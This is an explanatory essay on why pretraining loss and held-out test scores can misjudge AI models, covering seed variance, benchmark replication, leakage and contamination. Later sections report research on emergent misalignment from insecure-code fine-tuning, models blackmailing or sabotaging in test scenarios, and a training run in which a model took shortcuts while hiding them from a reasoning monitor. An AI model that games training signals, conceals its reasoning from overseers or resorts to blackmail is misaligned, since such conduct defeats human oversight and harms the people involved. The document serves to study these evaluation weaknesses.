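The first three models differ in loss by at most 0.002, but their ability scores differ by as much as 22 points, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the three but still scored below o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

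These comparisons are relevant to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability, not an upper one. Pachocki also acknowledges in his post that the measure leaves out advances made after pretraining, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They support the limit anyway, as one part of a larger scheme.

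Progress in ability also appears to have sped up without a matching change in loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of them. It coincided with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and which improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly at the time, and Don't Worry About the Vase observes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. The three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best, so progress elsewhere may have followed loss more closely.

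In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much ability comes from outside pretraining, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each underlying base model's loss on text newer than its training data, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a linear formula predicting ability score from this loss and release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, ability rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) of the pace of the best downloadable models.

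Ivanov also ran the calculation with web text, code and miscellaneous material and got much the same answer each time, which somewhat weakens Ord's complaint about code. Nineteen models is a small sample, and Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models. Still, the result suggests that pretraining loss partly predicts what a model does, but can't measure about half of recent progress.

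A developer who lowers a base model's loss while keeping the data similar and the later training the same can reasonably expect a more capable model on average, but the size of the gain on any one task is much less certain. An outsider can conclude almost nothing from a difference in loss between two companies' models, because each company measures loss on its own text. When loss stops falling, that is not evidence that the model has stopped becoming more capable.

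### One token in a million

For harm, the trouble starts with the averaging. Suppose that at one position in a million, the next token decides whether a reply is safe, such as the "not" in "do not mix these two cleaning products". One version of a model gives the safe token a probability of 0.99, and the next version gives it 0.5. The loss at that position rises from −ln 0.99, or 0.010, to −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Over a million positions, the mean rises by

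(0.693 − 0.010) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000007 nats

Even on the slow line that Cotra and Denain fitted, OpenAI's loss fell by that much every 16 minutes.

The effect in use is much larger. If the model writes 100 million 500-token replies a day, it produces 50 billion tokens, 50,000 of them at dangerous positions. If it picks tokens according to their probabilities and every alternative to the safe token is harmful, the old version gives dangerous advice about 500 times a day and the new one about 25,000 times.

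A developer would not notice this change in the mean loss. If the loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the mean over a billion independent tokens has a standard error of 0.00003 nats, about 46 times the change. Scoring both versions on the same text removes much of that noise, but retraining also shifts other probabilities, and a tiny gain among them is enough to hide the damage. If the probability of the right token rose from 50% to 50.4% at one position in 10,000, the mean loss would improve overall.

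The calculation also probably overstates the change in loss, because it assumes that the held-out text contains the dangerous position as often as real conversations do. OpenAI's evaluation text is code, which probably never includes a warning about cleaning products. If it doesn't, the change in loss would be exactly zero.

Loss can be just as misleading when it is high. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss on that text is infinite, yet few users would be harmed.

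The recorded token is also sometimes unsafe. If the held-out text includes a forum post that recommends mixing the two products, a model gets a lower loss by predicting the bad advice accurately. A model that better predicts what people write also better predicts their errors and threats. Whether an assistant repeats them depends largely on the second stage of training, which comes after the developer has measured the base model's loss. That stage often relies on a reward model, and low error in the reward model guarantees little about how the assistant will behave.

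As with any other corner case, a developer has to suspect the problem before testing for it. One who does can score the dangerous positions separately. The average loss there would rise from 0.010 to 0.693, and a few hundred examples would be enough to reveal the increase.

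## Experiments where models score alike but behave differently

Training the same kind of model twice on the same data usually produces two different models. Training starts from random values and takes the examples in random order, and both depend on a number called the seed, which developers often choose arbitrarily. If the two models get the same score on held-out data, developers cannot use that score to choose between them. Researchers have therefore trained many models in nearly the same way and compared them on other tests to find out how much models with the same score can differ in behaviour.

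D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) report the best-known experiments of this kind in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways. For example, two cancer models can score equally well even though one relies on the tumour and the other on the scanner's equipment number. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and the ones their training procedure enforces.

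### Two epidemics that start the same way

Underspecification doesn't require a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues begin with a standard model of an epidemic in a population of N people, of whom S can still catch the disease and I are infected:

dI/dt = βI × S/N − I/D

Here D is the number of days a person stays infectious, and β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone could still catch the disease. Early in the epidemic, nearly everyone can, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to

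dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately, so every pair of values with the same difference fits them equally well. Two such pairs for a city of a million people, where infections double every seven days, are:

| | Fit A | Fit B |
|---|---|---|
| Days infectious (D) | 20 | 1 |
| Infections per day from one case (β) | 0.15 | 1.1 |
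| Early growth rate per day (β − 1/D) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total infections from one early case (βD) | 3 | 1.1 |
| People infected at the peak | 300,000 | 4,300 |

The last row follows from the same equations. Infections peak when S falls to N/(βD), and the share of the population infected at that moment is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD). A city that used fit B to plan hospital beds could be short by a factor of 70, even though fit B matched the case counts as well as fit A.

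When D'Amour and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to simulated data, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the starting value the computer used for D, the average time a patient stays infectious. They had generated the data from the same equations, so a wrong model could not explain the differences. More early case counts barely help until enough people have caught the disease to slow its growth. Epidemiologists solve the problem with other information, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

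### Fifty copies of an image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues ran stress tests on trained networks. A stress test evaluates a model on inputs chosen to probe one requirement. A tester can score groups of cases separately, change the whole set of inputs in a known way, or alter single inputs and compare the answers, as in metamorphic testing.

They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Only the seed differed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from 300 million images, and varied only its fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on the data for a particular task. They tested both sets on ordinary photographs, on badly corrupted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with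 the standard deviation between copies in percentage points:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Distribution shift caused the fall in average accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7%, and it affected all the copies. The figures in brackets show underspecification. If the scores follow a normal curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by about half a point on ordinary photographs and by 11 points on pixelated ones. Chance can't explain the larger gap, because with 50,000 test images it would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points.

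For every corruption tested, the correlation between a copy's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on corrupted ones was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is less surprising given that the copies' differences in ordinary accuracy were small enough to be chance. Larger differences in accuracy were more informative. BiT was about ten points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and beat it on every stress test. The experiment is therefore evidence against using held-out accuracy to choose between models with nearly equal scores, but it doesn't show that accuracy is useless for comparing models in general.

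Scores also varied little between copies of a model on some tests, including ObjectNet, but two copies with similar scores often got different photographs wrong. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

In conventional software, compiling the same source code twice normally gives two programs that behave identically, so tests of one apply to the other. A machine-learning model retrained with a new random seed may fail a stress test that the original passed. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, and that comparing designs or training methods requires testing several models of each, trained with different seeds.

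### Medical models with the same test score

One model in the study was trained to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies with different random seeds and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two copies gave about equally reliable probabilities on the familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities differed markedly on the new one.

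The evidence from a model that identifies skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies of the model had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy varied more within some skin types. For one of the four types tested, the variation was larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, however, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

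Researchers used data from the UK Biobank to build 1,000 genetic risk scores for the pressure inside the eye. Each score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. People tend to inherit certain variants together, so researchers often group these into clusters and use one variant from each. Which variant they choose hardly affects predictions for the population that supplied the data, but it can greatly affect predictions for other populations.

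All 1,000 scores performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more among participants the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both groups and 0 no relation. A widely used rule for choosing variants did slightly better than the random choices in the British group, but not in the other group.

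D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients, using the records of 703,782 patients. The versions scored similarly, between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Their predictions depended partly on hospital routine. Nurses take most blood samples in the morning, so a test at another hour can mean that a doctor is already worried. When the researchers shifted the clock times in the records and removed blood tests that weren't needed for the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between versions. These changes also reversed some decisions by two versions that differed only in random seed, mostly at different points in the records for each version.

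In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test. The original versions could therefore have relied less on the time stamps without losing accuracy, but nothing in the training required them to. A skin classifier described in the same paper relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Because the doctors knew things that weren't visible in the photographs, any model with the best possible test score would have to use the ink. This flaw is harder to fix, since a new seed would not remove it and removing it could lower the score on the original data.

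D'Amour and Heller note that medical researchers already have a form of stress test, called external validation, which tests a model on data from another place or time.

### Language models trained from different seeds

D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were right between 96.0% and 96.5% of the time, but they differed in how much they relied on stereotypes about jobs. The researchers measured the correlation between each model's tendency to link "she" or "he" with a job and the share of women in that job in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to the model's accuracy. Earlier researchers had found about as wide a range between quite different types of model.

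Later work on text-generating models gives more reason to trust average scores. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. Only two runs were clear outliers, and both had shown sudden jumps in loss during training, so a developer watching the loss would have had a warning.

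The individual answers varied more. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5, which means that two models gave the same answer about 62% of the time on questions with four equally popular options. Van der Wal and colleagues also saw large differences in gender bias between seeds, but they suspected that the bias tests were unreliable. The same doubt applies to any stress test that is short or badly written, since an unreliable test also produces scattered results.

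The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and size may affect how much models differ. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025), larger models grew more alike again late in training, while the smaller ones never did. Predictions were more reliably similar across models for common words, which dominate the average loss, than for rare ones.

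Fine-tuning can bring back large differences even in big models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs, identical except for the seed, that taught a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or method that the researchers had tried. All three versions reasoned entirely in Greek, and at similar length. The rate of what the paper calls "fallback" ranged from 3% to 41%, but it moved with accuracy, so the difference in scores did indicate a difference in behavior. Because the models didn't score alike, this is a poor example of underspecification and a better argument against trusting a single training run.

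Seeds also affect safety scores. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared sets of five models fine-tuned on the same data. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. A developer who tested one version before and after a safety intervention could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the intervention.

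*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found the same weakness in reward models. It trained 25 of them, which had similar accuracy on familiar data but disagreed on unfamiliar data, especially when their pretraining had used different seeds. The disagreement tended to grow when a reward model was used to choose a chatbot's replies, because the chosen replies were ones that model scored highly. The worst case that Fluri and colleagues proved possible requires this combination of low error on familiar data and mistakes elsewhere, but the experiment doesn't show that such extreme cases are common.

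### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on thousands of programming requests answered with insecure code, in work that later appeared in *Nature*. The users in these examples hadn't asked for security holes, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards the model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the training examples contained no such behaviour.

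The rate of harmful answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected because they produced interesting behaviour, and a fairer figure of 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley's team also trained a control model on nearly the same code, in examples where the user explained that the insecure code was for educational purposes. Neither this model nor one trained on secure code started giving harmful answers to ordinary questions, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) later measured how often such models write insecure code and found that the educational version did so at a rate similar to the original. A test of the code alone would therefore not have separated the harmful model from the control.

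A low loss is not reassuring here, because the recorded answer for both models is insecure code and the loss measures how well they reproduce it. In most of the runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), including one that trained a model on risky financial advice, harmful answers to other questions became more common as the training loss fell. The loss was therefore related to the problem, but a developer would have interpreted its fall as an improvement.

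Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. At regular points in training, they measured how well a model had learned to write insecure code and how it completed 240 unrelated sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

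Seven training runs produced the effect. The table gives the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model's conduct was not significantly worse than its counterpart's, out of 40 training steps:

| Model and seed | Last safe step | Coding skill acquired by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 99% |
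| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 87% |

In two of the runs, the model had fully learned the skill before its conduct measurably changed, so the task score had already peaked and could not be used to detect the change. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, which on average would have kept 93% of the skill. But a developer can find out when to stop only by testing conduct at each checkpoint. "Safe" here means that 720 completions, scored by another language model, showed no statistically significant harm, so a small increase in harmful answers could have gone unnoticed.

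Only two of the 12 open models showed the effect with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it with one seed but not the other, so whether they became harmful depended partly on the seed, the arbitrary number that also differed between the copies of ResNet-50.

Other experiments support the view that the content of the answers, rather than fine-tuning in general, causes the problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes 104 control models, nearly all trained on the same prompts as the harmful models but with harmless answers. On average the controls showed no emergent misalignment. The one clear exception was a model trained on secure code, the only control data set that didn't reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart. Emergent misalignment can also occur in a model that has no safety training to undo. *Persona Features Control Emergent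 Misalignment* (2025) reports it in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

Dubiński and colleagues found that some models, including ones trained on the educational examples, misbehave only in particular contexts, so a model can do well on the standard questions and still misbehave elsewhere.

Reading the training data would have been more likely to reveal the problem than looking at the scores, because undisclosed security holes are suspicious in themselves. Software engineers similarly review code instead of relying on its tests.

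### Training on cases like the test

The obvious way to fix a model that fails a conduct test is to train it on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this at Anthropic. The test put the model in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging a competitor's research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases.

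The researchers generated similar situations, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. The rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the transcripts also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as many of these transcripts.

They then tried training on material much less similar to the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of test-like cases. But the models differed on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misconduct. The one trained on advice had the best overall result, while the researchers report that training on test-like cases hadn't reduced misconduct on held-out audits.

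Two models could therefore score about equally well on the original test even though only one had improved much elsewhere. Training on close imitations of the test cases makes the score a worse estimate of performance on new cases, even when no test case is copied. Kutasov and colleagues call the practice risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much. A programmer could similarly add a line to next_date that returns 1 March for 28 February 1900. The clerk's regression test would then pass, but the function would still return the wrong date for 28 February 2100.

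Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, partly on cases similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. The audit is also Anthropic's own and covers a finite list of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

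### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accidental experiment of this kind at Google. During training, a model can score well by taking a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Developers penalise shortcuts when they find them. In one run, the penalty also affected the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, something Google tries to avoid.

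Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone monitoring the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to signs of them, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end; those the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, and those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The word count would therefore have overstated even the decline in open discussion.

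In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. But the affected run was small and not part of any production model, and a single pair of runs can't show how strong the effect would be in others. A defect count in conventional software can become misleading in a similar way if managers punish programmers for reporting bugs, though the bugs remain in the code and can still be found there.

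### From stress tests to real use

None of these experiments measured how often the differences matter to users. If one in 100 of users' photographs is badly pixelated, a five-point gap between two copies of ResNet-50 on such photographs means only one extra error in 2,000. D'Amour and colleagues used the most severe level of corruption in their benchmark and did not estimate how common such images are in use.

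In another respect, their experiments probably understate the problem. Most varied only the seed, while developers also make other arbitrary choices, such as the size of each training step and how a network represents its data. D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying these would reveal many more models that score equally but behave differently. Few researchers have checked this on large language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that even comparisons between seeds are rare, because fine-tuning a large model is expensive.

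The experiments on behavior are even further from ordinary use. Betley's team trained only on insecure code, whereas a real data set would mix a few bad examples with many good ones. Kutasov and colleagues wrote their scenarios to tempt the model, so its 22% blackmail rate in them is not an estimate of how often it would normally blackmail users.

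## Repeating the test on new data

A held-out score comes with a guarantee only if nobody used the test data to choose the model, yet researchers have compared models on the same few test sets for years. The most direct check is to collect new data in the same way and test the models again. This tests two claims, that scores rank models correctly and that a score predicts how well a model will do, so that 83% means about 83 right answers in the next 100. The new results can support the first claim without supporting the second.

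### New photographs for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they returned to the photo-sharing site Flickr, gathered pictures from about the same years as the originals, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed a given object, which gave them 10,000 new images.

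They then tested published models from a decade of research. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, far more than the sampling error of about one point. The order of the models hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
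| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line describes the relation between the two ImageNet scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

An original score of 80% corresponds to 68.6% on the new images, and 70% corresponds to 57.5%, so a ten-point lead grew to about eleven. A developer could have relied on the old scores to choose a model, but promising a customer 83% accuracy would have overstated it by 11 points. Recht and colleagues equate that gap with about five years of progress in the field.

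### Why the accuracy fell

The most obvious explanation for the lower scores was reuse of the old test sets. If researchers had fitted their models to those particular images, the later models should have lost the most, because they had been tuned for longer. Each point gained on the old images would then have meant a gain of less than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues found the opposite on both benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, where the line relating new scores to old ones had a slope of 1.69, the best model lost 3 points and one of the oldest methods lost 12.5. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could not rule out that reuse had raised every model's old score by the same amount, since that would not have changed the slope.

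To see how much difficulty mattered, the researchers made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed in how many of the workers had to agree that a picture showed the object, and the researchers removed wrongly labelled pictures from all three by hand.

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who agreed | Average change in accuracy |
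|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

A seemingly minor decision about data cleaning changed accuracy by 14 points. The first row, the version behind the main result, was puzzling. The original images had an average agreement of 71%, so the matched images should have been about as easy to classify.

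*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to noise in the matching. In the paper's analogy, if you flip a pile of two-headed coins and a pile of fair coins ten times each, about one in 1,000 of the fair coins will come up heads every time. Those fair coins have the same record as the two-headed ones, but about half of their next flips will be tails. Similarly, the Flickr pool held many confusing photographs, and with only about ten workers judging each one, some got a high score by luck.

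When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, agreement averaged 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the supposedly matched ones. Correcting for this difference reduced the fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5, so about two-thirds of the apparent failure came from the new test rather than the old scores. Reuse might account for some or all of the rest, as might other small differences between the two sets of images.

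### Thousands of attempts on Kaggle

Competitions on the website Kaggle allow a cleaner check. Kaggle splits each test set into a public and a private part, normally at random. Contestants submit predictions for both parts but see only their public score until the competition ends. Since the two parts have the same mix of inputs, a public score that is consistently higher than the private one suggests overfitting from repeated use of the public part.

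*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 29 of the 34 competitions that used accuracy, the average difference between the two scores was within about two points, and these differences were centred on zero. Of the five exceptions, one had a non-random split, three had very small test sets, and one had a test set of about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Public and private scores still agreed closely in the busiest competition, which had 35,247 submissions.

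The top tenth of submissions, which had the most opportunity to fit the public data, showed somewhat larger gaps. Some of these gaps were too large to be chance, so mild overfitting probably occurred, but it typically lowered accuracy by less than one point and did not greatly change which submissions were best.

This is strong evidence in favour of held-out testing. A contestant could in theory recover the labels one at a time from the scores, but people who try to win by building better models evidently learn far less about the labels. This may be because standard methods produce similar models. Recht and colleagues noticed that many of the models they tested made the same mistakes on CIFAR-10, so picking the highest-scoring one depends less on luck. Roelofs and colleagues doubt that strict limits on reuse make test results more reliable, and consider distribution shift more pressing. They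 suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

### When a program does the tuning

A 2025 study by Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, seems to contradict them. The researchers had a program search for the best learning method and settings on 48 classification data sets. For each larger data set, the program trained on 1,000 examples and scored every candidate on the same 500 validation examples. It tried 250 candidates, using earlier scores to choose the next ones, and the researchers repeated the search 100 times. On average, the winner's validation accuracy was 3.3 points higher than its accuracy on untouched data for yes-or-no tasks, and 2.9 points for tasks with more classes.

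Part of that gap comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores. For a model that is right 85% of the time, a score on 500 examples has a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500), or 1.6 points. If 250 such models made their errors independently, the highest score would overstate accuracy by about 4.5 points. With 10,000 examples, it would overstate accuracy by about one point.

Schröder and colleagues also tested whether the search drifted towards candidates that suited the validation data, by checking whether later candidates had larger gaps, on average, than earlier ones. They detected this drift on 41 of the 48 classification data sets, though it was often small, and on only 3 of 16 data sets where the model had to predict a quantity. On one data set, validation scores overstated the accuracy of late candidates by about 0.8 points and that of the winning candidate by 2.2.

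The two studies are compatible because their conditions differed. The busiest Kaggle competition had 249,344 public test examples, about 500 times as many as the program had for validation. Kaggle's contestants also used their own judgement, whereas the program used the validation scores to choose its next candidate. Roelofs and colleagues averaged over many submissions, while the 3-point gap is for the program's single winning candidate, whose score is the most inflated by luck.

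More validation data helps, but less than one might hope. In tests on the same data set, the guided search overfitted 1.1 times as much as a random search with 100 validation examples, and 3.3 times as much with 5,000. The guided search still found better models. The validation scores were therefore good enough for choosing a model but not for stating its accuracy.

### Leakage

Repeated scoring gives developers only indirect information about the test data. Leakage is a more serious flaw, in which information about the answers reaches the model through its training data or inputs. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, mention a study that tried to predict high blood pressure using inputs that included whether a patient was taking drugs for it.

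Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients have high blood pressure and 300 of them take drugs for it. A model that predicts the condition for everyone on the drugs is right about those 300 and about the 600 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 90%. People who have not yet been diagnosed don't take the drugs, so the model misses every case among them. Repeating the test on new records from the same clinics would not expose this flaw, because those records would also list the drugs and the model would score about 90% again. To find the flaw, testers have to check which facts will be available when the model is in use.

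Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that together reported data leakage in 294 papers, a count they treat as a lower bound. The errors ranged from having no separate test set to putting images of the same patient in both the training and the test data. The reviews were not a random sample of science, so the count does not show what share of papers has leakage. Leakage can go unnoticed even in a prestigious journal. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a cancer paper that *Nature* published in 2020 had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage in it.

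They also reanalysed 12 papers on predicting civil wars whose authors had shared all their data and code. Four of the papers reported that complex machine-learning models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. The reanalysis found leakage in those four and in none of the others. In one, for example, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The leakage had made the scores too high and the ranking of the methods wrong.

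### Newly written arithmetic problems

Language models learn from enormous amounts of internet text, and many benchmarks are on the internet too, often with the answers. Researchers call overlap between the training text and a benchmark contamination. It matters less in conventional software. A programmer who has seen the tests for next_date can still write a correct function, and a colleague can read the code to check that it isn't just a list of the tested dates. Nobody can inspect a language model this way, so researchers write new questions.

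Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. People wrote 1,205 similar problems without help from a language model. The researchers kept this new set, GSM1k, unpublished and matched it to GSM8k by the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. Other people, asked to pick out the one new problem among four old ones, succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old.

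The models available in mid-2024 scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost little or none. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so the losses did not mean that the affected models had only memorised answers.

Contamination explained only part of the drop in accuracy. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more, but the correlation was a modest 0.36. One heavily affected model assigned that text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had trained on a few of the test problems but lost almost no accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had trained on problems very similar to those in GSM8k or released whichever version scored best on it.

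### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI gave up

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, partly because of the quality of its tests. OpenAI had asked experienced engineers to examine 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and the engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests imported a function by a name that was not in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another, the description covered one bug but the tests covered three. METR's maintainers had also rejected many patches that passed the benchmark's tests, so the tests were too lenient in some respects and too strict in others.

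The audited tasks were unusually hard, so the flaw rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, but at least 82 of its 500 tasks were flawed. If none of those 82 could be solved without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

The other reason was that models had already encountered some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning referred to the later version of the software that introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised material. All three reproduced details of the original fixes, and in one case Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number. The probing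 proves that the models had this exposure, but does not measure how many points it added to their scores.

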